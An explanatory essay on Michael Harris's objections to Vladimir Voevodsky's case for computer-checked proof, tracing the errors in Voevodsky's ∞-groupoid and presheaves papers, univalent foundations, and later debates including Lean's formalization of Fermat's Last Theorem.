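# Michael Harris on Vladimir Voevodsky, errors in mathematics and the case for computer-checked proof

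## What errors did Voevodsky find, and why did they lead him to computer proof checking?

Vladimir Voevodsky (1966–2017) was a Moscow-born mathematician who worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1998. In 2002 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, for his work on motivic cohomology and the Milnor conjecture, according to Grayson (2018), in *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*. In the following years he worked increasingly on formalization, which means writing definitions and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check every step. He did so because he had published mistakes that other mathematicians had read for years without noticing.

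Since 2011, Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, has disputed the conclusion Voevodsky drew from these errors. Harris has argued against it in his book *Mathematics without Apologies* (2015), a blog of the same name, a column for the magazine Quanta, talks and the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner*. How strongly a handful of errors can support that conclusion depends a good deal on what kind of errors they were.

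### The theorem on ∞-groupoids

Two shapes have the same homotopy type if, roughly, squashing and stretching can turn either into the other. Topologists use homotopy groups to tell homotopy types apart. The group π₁ records the loops in a shape, π₂ the ways of wrapping an ordinary sphere around inside it, π₃ the ways of wrapping a sphere one dimension higher, and so on.

Alexander Grothendieck had proposed replacing the shape with an algebraic structure. Its objects are the shape's points, its arrows are the paths between points, its arrows between arrows are the deformations of one path into another, and so on through infinitely many levels. Every path can be reversed, so every arrow has some sort of inverse. This structure is an ∞-groupoid (an n-groupoid if it stops at level n), and Grothendieck's idea was that ∞-groupoids and homotopy types contain the same information.

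Paths obey the laws of algebra only loosely. If someone follows paths p, q and r in order, the two ways of bracketing them give the same route at different speeds, so they agree only up to a further deformation. A weak ∞-groupoid records all these further deformations, which makes it very complicated to work with. In a strict ∞-groupoid, the laws hold exactly. In the two-page note *∞-Groupoids as a model for a homotopy category*, Voevodskii and Kapranov (1990) claimed that ∞-groupoids with exact associativity and exact identities can capture every homotopy type, provided that the laws for inverses need hold only up to deformation. (Voevodsky later dated the paper to 1989; the journal received it in January 1990.) A longer version with the proof followed in 1991.

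The claim is false, and it fails for about the simplest shape one could try, the surface of a ball. Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, gave the counterexample in 1998. Fix a point x on the sphere and consider patches of surface, a and b, whose whole edge sits at x. One can join two patches side by side, written a ∘ b, or one after the other, written a • b. In a strict groupoid these operations satisfy an exact exchange law:

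(a ∘ b) • (c ∘ d) = (a • c) ∘ (b • d)

Now let e be the patch that never leaves x. It acts as an identity for both operations, and feeding it into the law gives

a • b = (a ∘ e) • (e ∘ b) = (a • e) ∘ (e • b) = a ∘ b

a • b = (e ∘ a) • (b ∘ e) = (e • b) ∘ (a • e) = b ∘ a

So a ∘ b and b ∘ a are exactly equal, whereas in an actual space they are not. There, one can turn a ∘ b into b ∘ a by sliding the patches past each other. This can be done in two ways, and going out by one and back by the other traces something three-dimensional, an element of π₃. This construction is called the Whitehead product. It turns a pair of elements of π₂ into an element of π₃, and for the sphere it is not zero. In a strict groupoid it can only produce zero, because the two sides are already equal and there is nothing to slide. This problem does not arise one dimension lower, where strict 2-groupoids capture all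 homotopy types up to dimension 2, according to nLab's *homotopy hypothesis*.

Much of this was folklore before 1998, and Simpson credits several predecessors. But Kapranov and Voevodsky had used an unusual way of turning a groupoid back into a space, and it was not clear that the earlier negative results applied to it. Simpson's proof therefore assumes little more about the conversion than that it preserves homotopy groups. Suppose some strict 3-groupoid did match the sphere up to dimension 3. Simpson replaces it with an equivalent one and builds a map from that to a groupoid whose only non-zero homotopy group is the third. The map preserves π₃. When the groupoids are converted back into spaces, the map gives a non-zero element of the sphere's third cohomology group, which is impossible because the sphere is two-dimensional and that group is zero.

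Simpson's result was that if two propositions in the 1991 paper are right, then its main theorem is wrong. Together, the two propositions assert that the conversion preserves homotopy groups. Something in the paper had to be false, but Simpson could not identify which line.

Voevodsky (2014), in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, recalls that he and Kapranov had already considered an objection similar to the counterexample and talked each other out of it. Because nobody had located a mistake in either the theorem's proof or the counterexample, he stuck with the theorem: "I was sure that we were right until the fall of 2013". Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged him and Kapranov about it. A second argument against it, in Ara's *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012), did not immediately convince him either. In August 2013,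 the Institute for Advanced Study's *Homotopy Type Theory* (2013) still described the theorem as proved.

Even after Voevodsky conceded, the faulty step remained unidentified. Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people now sided with Simpson but that, as far as he knew, it was still unclear where the mistake was. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020), Hadzihasanovic traced it to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations". The counterexample is again the sphere. Two diagrams that slide a past b in opposite directions are the same in strict algebra, so by that sentence some chain of moves should connect them, but any such chain would force the Whitehead product to vanish. Hadzihasanovic wrote on the Category Theory Zulip, a discussion forum,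 of having known the error "for a while" before learning from a conversation there that anyone might want it in print.

The theorem as stated cannot be repaired, but parts of the idea survive. Hadzihasanovic re-proved a version of the first half of the 1991 paper. In *Weak units and homotopy 3-types*, Joyal and Kock showed that in dimension 3, for connected shapes in which every loop can be shrunk to a point, it is enough to loosen the identities and keep everything else strict.

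### Bloch's gap and the presheaves lemma

The other two errors belong to motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to the shapes defined by polynomial equations, much as ordinary cohomology does for topological shapes. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking paper, "Algebraic Cycles and Higher K-theory". Soon afterwards Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its Lemma 1.1, which by Voevodsky's account left nearly all of the paper's claims without support. The repair, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with thirty pages and took many more years to win acceptance. Voevodsky, plainly bothered, adds that the repair used an older result of Mark Spivakovsky, who around the same time announced a proof of another famous conjecture, resolution of singularities. People believed that proof for several years before someone found a mistake in it.

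Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander had meanwhile found a way to avoid Bloch's lemma that relied on a paper Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers". In 1999–2000 he lectured on this material at the Institute for Advanced Study, and Pierre Deligne, also a Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma in the paper was wrong, and that the lemma as stated could not be saved. He found a weaker and more complicated lemma that turned out to be enough for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006. The Institute's *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, identifies the false statement as Lemma 4.23 of the version printed in 2000.

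The ∞-groupoid theorem was false, but the theorems people had been using from the motivic work turned out to be true, because the false lemma had a substitute and Bloch's paper got its missing proof. Someone who had trusted those theorems all along would have been right about them, even though the original proofs did not work.

### From the errors to the computer

The error that frightened Voevodsky was the one in the presheaves paper. "This story got me scared", he writes, directly after telling it. He went looking for a usable proof assistant "around 2000", and in September 2002 he emailed the mathematician Daniel Grayson to ask whether anyone was working on a computer language for mathematical structures and proofs (Grayson 2022, *Voevodsky's contribution to the foundation of mathematics*). Asvin G. (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematical Experiments*, presents the ∞-groupoid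 affair as the experience that turned Voevodsky towards computers. That cannot be right, because in 2002 Voevodsky still thought the ∞-groupoid theorem was true, and he would think so for another decade.

It scared Voevodsky that several groups had worked through the paper in seminars from 1993 on, and had built on it, without seeing the problem. He thought this happened because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when its author has a good name and the argument is tedious to verify and resembles others known to be sound. The ∞-groupoid affair, once he understood it, fitted the same pattern, since by 1998 both authors had reputations that made people reluctant to press the point.

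Voevodsky saw the same problem in the work he wanted to do next. Around the time of the presheaves discovery, he was developing what he called 2-theories, higher-dimensional mathematics in which a single "formula" could be a three-dimensional diagram with numbered arrows. Writing it up as rigorously as he thought necessary would take enormous effort and produce a text that hardly anyone could read. Mistakes in much simpler arguments had taken years to surface, so it was unclear who would catch the ones here. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations*, the abstract of one of his talks, describes a mathematician's work as 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and says that more original insights need more verification afterwards. The percentages are an impression, not a measurement, but if he was right that originality increases the need for checking, the system of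 trust is weakest for the newest mathematics.

Voevodsky also worried about the subject as a whole. Proofs rest on other proofs, so a flaw in one spreads to those that depend on it, and he told Quanta Magazine (2015) of "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes". He concluded from all this that the only long-term solution was to have computers verify his abstract constructions.

The early steps of this reasoning have better support than the last one. Voevodsky's own case is good evidence that a wrong lemma can sit in a well-studied paper for six or seven years. But the old method worked once somebody applied it, since the mistake came to light when Deligne was reading line by line. There weren't enough readers with Deligne's ability and patience for every paper that needed one. There probably never will be, but that is different from claiming that only a machine can do the job, and Voevodsky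 moves between the two claims rather quickly.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people write formal proofs and which accepts only valid steps. Many proof assistants, including Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean, use type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, 3 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type. To check a proof, the program works out the expression's type and compares it with the statement the author set out to prove.

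Here is a complete theorem in Lean. It asserts that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true.

```
theorem flip_and (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The name h stands for a given proof of "A and B", which is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. The second line makes a new pair with the two proofs swapped. Lean works out that h.right has type B and h.left has type A, so the new pair has type "B and A". That matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author had kept the original order, Lean would have computed the type "A and B", found that it differs from "B and A", and reported an error. The result of the check does not depend on the author's reputation or on the argument's resemblance to others that worked.

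Longer proofs work the same way. In Grayson's slides, declaring that something is a group (a set with a well-behaved multiplication) requires supplying the set, the unit, the inverse and the multiplication, along with a proof of each law they obey. The sentence in Lemma 3.4 that starts "Therefore there exists" is the kind of place where a proof assistant would have stopped Kapranov and Voevodsky, because they would have had to produce the sequence of transformations and could not have done so. A proof assistant guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant.

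### Why new foundations as well

Proof-checking programs had existed since Automath in 1968, but in 2000 none of them suited Voevodsky's kind of mathematics. He came to blame the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians usually take set theory as their official basis but ignore it in their daily work, which a computer cannot do.

Grayson illustrates the trouble with the silly question of whether 2 is an element of 4. In set theory every number has to be a set. The answer is yes if one defines 4 as {0, 1, 2, 3}, and no if one defines it as {3}, which works just as well for arithmetic. The two versions of the natural numbers are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, and any working mathematician would treat them as the same. But in set theory they are different objects with different properties, so whoever formalizes a proof has to justify each passage from one to the other.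 This is a nuisance for numbers, but it would have overwhelmed the work on structures like the 2-theories, where almost everything holds only up to equivalence. Voevodsky himself complained that the existing systems could not directly express statements about such objects at all.

His answer, univalent foundations, starts from type theory and treats a type as a homotopy type, which is roughly a shape. The elements of the type are points, and a proof that two elements are equal is a path between them. There can be several different paths, so "x = y" is itself a type, possibly with many elements. Types fall into levels. In a proposition, any two elements are equal; in a set, any two elements are equal in at most one way; at the next level, the equalities between two elements form a set. Voevodsky recalls as a breakthrough his realization that the level after sets consists of groupoids rather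 than categories, as he had long supposed.

The central rule is the univalence axiom. An equivalence between types X and Y, written X ≃ Y, is a function from X to Y that reaches each element of Y from just one element of X. The axiom states that

(X = Y) ≃ (X ≃ Y)

Under the univalence axiom, identity between two types is equivalent to equivalence between them. Proving that X equals Y is the same as giving an equivalence from X to Y, and anything proved about X then carries over to Y. For example, there are two equivalences between the type with elements yes and no and the type with elements 0 and 1, because yes can go to 0 or to 1, so the two types are equal in two distinct ways. Awodey (2014), in *Structuralism, Invariance, and Univalence*, describes the axiom as capturing the everyday habit of identifying isomorphic objects, and notes that it is incompatible with conventional foundations.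 The sets {0, 1} and {2, 3}, for instance, are isomorphic but not equal.

The link between groupoids and shapes, the subject of the false 1990 theorem, was thus part of the inspiration for Voevodsky's univalent foundations. These foundations don't depend on the false theorem, because weak ∞-groupoids do model all homotopy types. Computer checking has also turned out not to depend on univalence. Mathematicians have formalized a great deal in Lean, whose logic contradicts the univalence axiom by treating any two proofs of the same equality as equal. Voevodsky had treated computer checking and univalence as one project. In an interview that a reader translated in the comments to *Vladimir Voevodsky, June 4, 1966* (2017), he said he had almost no doubt that his foundations would soon replace set theory.

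He first presented the ideas in public in Munich in November 2009. In 2012–13 he helped run a special year on them at the Institute, where about two dozen mathematicians wrote a six-hundred-page book in under six months. By March 2014, when he lectured from the slides *Univalent Foundations* (Voevodsky, 2014), he was doing his own mathematics in a proof assistant and no longer worried about mistakes in it. He expected everyone else to do the same eventually, and thought that every year of delay meant needless misery. He conceded that most mathematicians still did not believe it was a good idea.

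## How did Harris answer Voevodsky in his book and on his blog?

Harris recalls hearing Voevodsky predict in 2011 that within five years no serious journal would accept a mathematical article without a formal verification. The five-year figure comes from Harris's memory, but it fits the confidence Voevodsky showed in the interview in *Vladimir Voevodsky, June 4, 1966*.

Harris has answered ever since that asserting a standard is not enough to impose it. He borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea of a practice, a shared activity such as chess or farming that has its own notion of doing it well. A new rule has to fit the values that people in the practice already hold. Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. In *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, Harris (2021) lists beauty, understanding and influence, and doubts that automated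 checkers will help with any of them.

The forecast did not come true. In that same January 2021 talk, Harris still described compulsory verification as something that colleagues were "already cheerfully predicting".

Mike Shulman, a mathematician who works on homotopy type theory, also thought Voevodsky's timetable was far too short, but for a different reason. After a discussion with Harris on Harris's blog, Shulman (2015) argued in *The Revolution Will Not Be Formalized* that checking a proof by computer usually took much more work than writing it on paper, even after the author had learned to use an awkward program. The effort was clearly worthwhile for a few enormous proofs, such as those of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, because reasonable people might wonder whether they contained a mistake. It was not yet worthwhile for an ordinary proof that any colleague could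 read. Shulman could imagine a critical mass of mathematicians checking their own work by computer, after which journals might require it, much as many now require submissions in the typesetting language LaTeX. He guessed that this would take about 100 years, if it happened at all, and would feel gradual to the people living through it.

Shulman attributes the delay to the effort formalizing takes, while Harris talks about values, and Voevodsky's failed forecast doesn't show which of them is right. If the obstacle is mostly effort, resistance should fade as the programs improve, and Voevodsky was wrong only about the date. But Shulman's forecast of 100 years is no more reliable than Voevodsky's of five, because he extrapolated from the tools of 2015, when people had to do most of the formalizing themselves.

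Harris's word "assert" is also a little unfair to Voevodsky, who worked hard to persuade people. The World Economic Forum (2015) reprinted an account of a train journey on which Voevodsky spent 15 minutes writing a single definition in Coq on his laptop while the logician Steve Awodey watched. Voevodsky was trying to get Awodey to do his mathematics that way, and could point to the mistakes that he and his readers had missed as a reason to do so.

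### Tricks and routine computations

In the newsletter post *Zeroth day*, Harris describes much of *Mathematics without Apologies* as a critique of claims that mathematics is useful. Voevodsky is not the book's main target, and his programme comes up in a discussion of tricks. In *"Mathematics without Apologies," by Michael Harris*, a review of the book, Avner Ash explains that a trick is a surprising argument that jumps "from peak to peak" and avoids a deeper study of the ground in between. Mathematicians enjoy tricks but slightly distrust them.

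Harris quotes the American Mathematical Society's advice that authors leave out routine computations, meaning those that don't depend on unexpected tricks, and instead give the starting point, describe the procedure and state the outcome. He argues that if publications have to be "cleared by automated proof checkers", as Voevodsky wants, the Society will have to reverse this advice. Authors will have to include every routine computation, because the checker will not have been programmed to distinguish tricks from routine. Harris suggests that mathematicians' mixed feelings about tricks, and even their sense that tricks are a separate genre, will then look like a passing feature of "the mathematics of the human period".

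In his course slides *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, Harris (2020) reproduces a summary of his view by the historian Stephanie Dick. To a computer, every step of a proof is the same, whereas a human reader looks for the "key" step, which shows why the theorem is true. A reader who can't find that step may accept every line and still feel they haven't understood the proof.

Shulman came across the passage while skimming the book and replied on 26 May 2015 that "almost none of this is true", though he thought the confusion forgivable in someone who had not used the software. The computer needs the routine steps, but the human reader doesn't have to see them. An author can keep both versions in one file, as people do with literate Agda, a format for another proof assistant, Agda. One command extracts the formal proof for the machine, and another produces an article without the dull computations.

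His other point was that routine steps are the easiest ones to automate, so that eventually authors might not have to write them at all. A small example in Lean shows what he had in mind:

```
example (a b : ℤ) : (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by ring
```

The user states the identity and adds the word "ring", which calls a procedure that does the algebra and assembles a formal proof. Lean then checks this proof, which contains every tedious step without anyone having to type them. Shulman thought mathematicians would not widely adopt proof assistants until this kind of automation was robust, because they don't want to write out the routine computations either.

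A commenter, Gershom B, added that routine computations are probably the most likely to be wrong. Shulman started to write that this hardly matters, since everyone knows how a routine computation should come out, but then remembered that people outside his field sometimes compute things without knowing the answer in advance. A slip could lead someone to believe that an obstruction vanishes when it doesn't, and a false theorem could follow. This is a more serious problem for the Society's advice than anything in Harris's passage. The faulty step in the ∞-groupoid proof was also asserted without being written out. Leaving out the routine parts is considerate to the reader, but it also removes some of the places where a reader might have caught a mistake.

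Shulman's reply thus refutes Harris's passage as a prediction about what authors will have to publish. Harris's underlying observation still holds, because a proof assistant certifies the trick and the bookkeeping in the same way, and somebody still has to write the version that tells readers which is which. Shulman agrees that a computer check "doesn't absolve you from explaining it clearly to humans", and he expects referees to have more time for exposition once they no longer have to hunt for mistakes. In his 2021 talk Harris fears the opposite, that nobody except the author and the machine will need to understand the proof. The software doesn't determine which will happen, since a journal could demand a readable article alongside the formal proof or stop expecting one. Shulman describes his optimism as faith in the mathematical community.

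### "No comment"

Much of this argument took place on blogs in the spring of 2015. In *Breakfast at the n-Category Café*, Riehl (2015) directed readers of that group blog to a discussion under way on Harris's own blog. The discussion continued in the comments on Harris's later posts, including one dated 13 May and titled "Univalent Foundations: No Comment".

Jacob Lurie gave the same two-word answer. He wrote *Higher Topos Theory*, a standard work on the kind of higher-dimensional mathematics that Voevodsky wanted his foundations to serve, so one might have expected him to take an interest. The following February, Farrell (2016), in *Jacob Lurie and Higher Topos Theory?*, asked a mailing list why Lurie seemed to have had no part in homotopy type theory. Kevin Quirin replied that Lurie, when asked, had said only "no comments", and had explained himself a bit more on Harris's blog. Shulman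 had talked to Lurie about homotopy type theory and found that he wasn't very interested and seemed to prefer arguments from category theory.

Urs Schreiber, who wanted homotopy type theory to succeed, told the list that he could name many other leading homotopy theorists who were just as dismissive. He thought they had good grounds, because homotopy type theory was still working out the most accessible homotopy groups of spheres. Ordinary homotopy theory had been at that stage in the 1950s, before it acquired stabilization and spectral sequences, the methods it mostly relies on today. That same week Voevodsky was giving what he had announced as a "marathon" of talks on C-systems, a piece of technical groundwork for type theory, at a programme in Bonn on higher structures in geometry and physics. By Schreiber's account, most of the audience couldn't see why they should care. Shulman defended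 the groundwork as necessary but conceded that if a homotopy theorist asked what the subject could do for them, the answer was "right now, not much". Bas Spitters was more cheerful, and reported that the lecture room in Bonn was half full of interested higher category theorists.

This was early 2016, when Voevodsky's five years were almost over. The mathematicians whose work was closest to his new language mostly found no use for it, as one would expect from Harris's argument about values. But this is evidence about univalent foundations, while the forecast Harris reports was about computer checking.

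Shulman had noticed people confusing homotopy type theory with formalization, and he thought this was making them dislike one because of the other. Shulman (2015), in *What's so HoTT about Formalization?*, points out that homotopy type theory is a set of rules for manipulating symbols, on the same level as set theory, and that people can use either with or without a computer. He and his co-authors wrote the 2013 book *Homotopy Type Theory* to show that the subject doesn't need a computer. Users of the proof assistant Mizar, meanwhile, had formalized a huge amount of mathematics in a system much like ordinary set theory.

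The two subjects became linked partly because type theory is also the basis of several programming languages, and so already had a following among computer scientists, and partly because Voevodsky, a charismatic Fields medalist, campaigned for both. Proof assistants also have practical advantages for homotopy type theorists. A proof by induction about all natural numbers requires proving two statements, one about zero and one about the step from n to n + 1. For the types that homotopy type theorists study, there may be four, six or ten statements, often with one induction nested inside another, and just working out what they are on paper can take a while. A proof assistant lists them automatically. It also catches mistakes, which helps because the subject is so new that even specialists don't fully trust their intuition.

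Shulman described univalence as one incremental improvement among many and did not think it would suddenly make checking practical for everyone. A reader called Osman passed on an argument he attributed to Voevodsky, that in set theory the complexity of describing an object grows roughly exponentially with its level of abstraction, and that homotopy type theory avoids this. Shulman, who admitted he had little experience of formalizing complicated mathematics, suspected that the argument was exaggerated. He expected the new foundations to shorten the work by some factor, possibly a large one.

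Later events bear him out. Sterling (2025), speaking to a seminar on homotopy type theory, said the field had failed to keep the interest of mainstream mathematicians after a flurry in the 2010s, and that they had "overwhelmingly flocked to Lean". They adopted a proof assistant even though they had rejected Voevodsky's foundations, so Lurie's lack of interest in the foundations gives little support to Harris's case against compulsory checking.

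### Deligne and Newspeak

Harris also cites Pierre Deligne, who had checked Voevodsky's presheaves paper line by line. According to Harris, Deligne said in a lecture on univalent foundations that they reminded him of Newspeak, the language in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that was meant to make heretical thoughts impossible to express. Harris uses the remark in a broader argument that it would be bad to impose a language that fixed the paradigm in advance, because what people call progress in mathematics has always consisted in subverting paradigms. He is confident that mathematicians would eventually break out of such a language.

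Deligne also saw some merit in univalent foundations, however. The Institute for Advanced Study's *What do we mean by "equal"* (2018) is the abstract of a lecture he gave at Voevodsky's memorial conference that September. In univalent foundations, one can only ask whether two things are equal if they have the same type. The abstract describes this as closer to mathematical practice than the usual set-theoretic notion of equality. A rule like that excludes some questions, but many of them are ones no mathematician wants to ask, such as whether 2 is an element of 4.

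Two days before the lecture, Commelin (2018), in *Deligne on univalence*, had started a discussion among Lean users by posting links to the abstract and to a blog post that Harris had already written about it. After the lecture, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, asked the group about a harder case that Deligne had also raised, in the last few minutes. Topologists know many ways of wrapping a sphere of dimension n + k around a sphere of dimension n, and each gives a recipe for turning n-dimensional spheres inside any space into (n + k)-dimensional ones. These recipes ought to apply to the types of univalent foundations, since those types are supposed to be shapes. But the topologists' spheres are built out of sets of points, and Reid Barton answered that he did not know how to define a map in either direction between such spaces and the types that stand in for them. Mario Carneiro thought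 that in standard homotopy type theory one could describe the correspondence only from outside the system. He added that an extension called cohesive type theory had been developed to deal with such questions.

So topologists would want to say something that was hard to express in the language as it stood. The remedy was to extend the language, which nobody in Orwell's novel is free to do. The comparison works as a warning against making one formal system compulsory, but much less well as an objection to using one.

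In the 2021 talk, Harris's own example of heretical thinking concerns Buzzard's definition of a complex number in Lean as a pair of real numbers. Harris points out that this might conflict with the definition in some other proof assistant. Voevodsky's univalence axiom was meant to resolve such clashes between equivalent definitions, at least within a single system.

### What Harris says about the errors

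Harris answers Voevodsky's forecast and programme in the book's passage on proof checkers, in the 2020 slides and in the 2021 talk. He does not discuss the false theorem on ∞-groupoids or the faulty lemma on presheaves, or claim that they were unimportant or atypical.

For the book, the dates may be part of the explanation. In a blog post also titled *Mathematics Without Apologies*, Corfield (2015) mentions having reviewed the manuscript for the publisher eighteen months earlier, which would be around September 2013. Voevodsky conceded the ∞-groupoid error that autumn and gave his public account of his mistakes in March 2014. Harris could have added something before publication, but he had drafted the book before Voevodsky gave that account.

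That does not explain the later slides, from 2020, in which Harris gave his students a list of six reasons not to trust humans with mathematics. Voevodsky appears under the fifth, "Humans get bored", in a sentence by Daniel Grayson about relieving referees of the tedium of checking proofs. He does not appear under the third, that humans make mistakes, although fear of mistakes had driven him to computers.

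## Does Harris think errors make machine checking necessary?

Harris agrees that mathematicians publish mistakes, but he doesn't think this obliges them to let machines check their work. Voevodsky's conclusion also depends on three other claims. Harris says very little about whether undetected errors are common or harmful enough to threaten the literature, has mixed views on whether computer checking is the right remedy, and firmly opposes requiring mathematicians to use it.

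### What Harris accepts and what he disputes

In an essay for Silicon Reckoner, Harris admits to "more than my share of mistakes, many of them in print". His 2020 slides, *Can mathematics be done by machine?*, include the stronger claim that most actual proofs contain mistakes. That claim appears under an ironic heading about reasons not to trust humans with mathematics, so he may be presenting the other side's case. Either way, he concludes only that deductive reasoning doesn't make people immune to error. On the next slide he asks why anyone is ready to trust machines more than human beings.

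In the 2021 talk, Harris comes closest to saying how much errors matter. After listing beauty, understanding and influence, he adds that one also hopes a proof is valid, which he says is "almost always a routine matter for mathematicians". That claim is consistent with the slides if most mistakes are small. But he gives no evidence for "almost always", and Voevodsky worried about the exceptions.

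Harris accepts computer checking for some purposes. He understands why programmers want it, and he describes Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, as involving too much software for people to verify. But he sees little point in it for ordinary research. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, a Silicon Reckoner post he wrote after the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he calls formalizing mathematical research "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". He had toyed with forbidding anyone to formalize his future papers. Hales told him this was irresponsible, since it might ultimately encourage industry to build bridges that collapse and airplanes that crash. (Hales later explained that he had meant software bugs.) Harris found the danger remote, and he is probably right. But Voevodsky worried about mathematicians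 relying on other mathematicians' lemmas, which can be a problem even if it never leads to an engineering failure.

Harris explains his opposition to compulsion in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, where he distinguishes a value from a point of view. Formalization bores him, but he does not object if other people find it enlightening or fun, which he calls a value. It becomes a point of view when they insist that other mathematicians are wrong not to formalize and will eventually have to. He thinks computer scientists "can just butt out" of that question.

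The distinction works well for tastes but less well for reliability, because an author who publishes a wrong lemma causes problems for everyone who uses it. How serious those problems are overall depends on how common and how harmful undetected errors are, a question Harris mostly does not address.

### A proof as the start of a conversation

Harris gave his own account of what a proof is in a 2019 Quanta Magazine column, *Why the Proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem Doesn’t Need to Be Enhanced*. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. A gap appeared a few months later, and Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor closed it the following year. In 2017 Harris heard two logicians suggest ways to improve on the proof, including verifying it by computer. They said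 that colleagues were surprised at number theorists' lack of interest.

Harris answers by sketching the argument. It is enough to consider exponents that are odd primes, so suppose that

aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ

for some odd prime p. Gerhard Frey used such a solution to write down an elliptic curve, which in its usual form is

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

The curve gives rise to a Galois representation, an infinite family of related equations. Number theorists expected every representation of this kind to correspond to a modular form, a sort of two-dimensional relative of the sine and cosine functions. Ken Ribet showed that if this one did, there would also have to be a modular form of "weight 2 and level 2", and no such form exists. Wiles proved the missing step, that the representation does correspond to a modular form, so there is no solution.

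In 2016 ten mathematicians met in Princeton and extended Wiles's method to a new setting. Harris thinks that if they had been asked to write out Wiles's proof as a sequence of deductions, they would have produced ten different versions, each of which could rightly be called Wiles's proof. So he thinks it is a mistake to treat the published text as the proof. He sees the text as a "point of departure for an open-ended dialogue", and considers checking it by computer too modest a goal.

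This is mainly an argument about what makes a proof valuable, but it also suggests why number theorists trust this one. Ten people who have worked through a proof by different routes have probably tested it better than a single referee could. Few proofs get that much attention, though, and even then readers can miss errors. Several seminars studied Voevodsky's presheaves paper without noticing the false lemma.

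Most people in the conversation took one part of Wiles's proof, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on trust. Harris's slides mention that Kevin Buzzard, who leads the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, understood every step of the proof except this theorem. Wiles had relied on it because experts had checked it. Buzzard wondered whether people in the future could reconstruct the theorem's proof from the written literature, or whether some of the arguments were only "known to the experts".

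This question got a partial answer in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the company's AI model Claude took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic adds in a technical account that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. In *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, Buzzard explains that the proof follows a 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and uses the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. In Harris's terms, the computer checked one of the many versions of Wiles's proof.

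Hardly anyone had doubted the theorem, so it would be odd to count this as a success against error. Buzzard, in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, tells his audience that "Everyone knows the proof is fine" before giving his other reasons for formalizing it. But people no longer have to take the experts' word for Langlands–Tunnell.

People do have to trust Lean instead, and Lean has had bugs. In the same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof of the theorem, a few lines long, that Lean accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in the next release candidate. Harris asks why anyone should trust machines more than people. A partial answer is that once someone has found and fixed a bug in a program, anyone can run the old proofs through the repaired version, which they can't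 do with a referee.

### The Central Dogma and Jeremy Avigad

In early 2022 Harris gave the name "Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism" to the view he was arguing against, that a proof is a sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. He took the name from Francis Crick's central dogma of molecular biology, after hearing the mathematician Giuseppe Longo compare the two.

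His main example was a 2020 passage by Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University. Avigad wrote that a statement in ordinary mathematical prose is a theorem if and only if one can use fixed rules to derive its translation into a formal language. On this view, which philosophers call the standard view, mathematicians who judge a proof correct are in effect judging that such a derivation exists, whether or not they would put it that way.

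The "if" part is fairly uncontroversial. The mathematician Timothy Gowers remarked that someone who has formalized a proof in Coq or Lean has "definitely got a proof", and Harris agrees, though he dislikes the suggestion that a proof is an object one can get. The "only if" part is more doubtful. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that being formalizable is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematical practice. In a discussion on Silicon Reckoner, Wolfson said that if mathematicians accepted a result that no existing formal system could express, he expected logicians would invent a new system instead of rejecting the result, though he knew of no such result. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought formalization was beside the point. He pointed out that the flawed proofs by Poincaré and Lefschetz that Weatherall and Wolfson discuss were not only informal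 but also not rigorous, so the argument would count equally against rigour, which most mathematicians want to keep.

Harris defined a machine as "a device for eliminating ambiguity", then restated this as a device for eliminating freedom. One reader replied that a washing machine expands his freedom. Harris admits that there are good reasons to give up some freedoms, such as the freedom to change a term's meaning in the middle of a sentence. The freedom to write "Therefore there exists" without producing the object may be another one worth giving up, since the proof of the false ∞-groupoid theorem depended on it.

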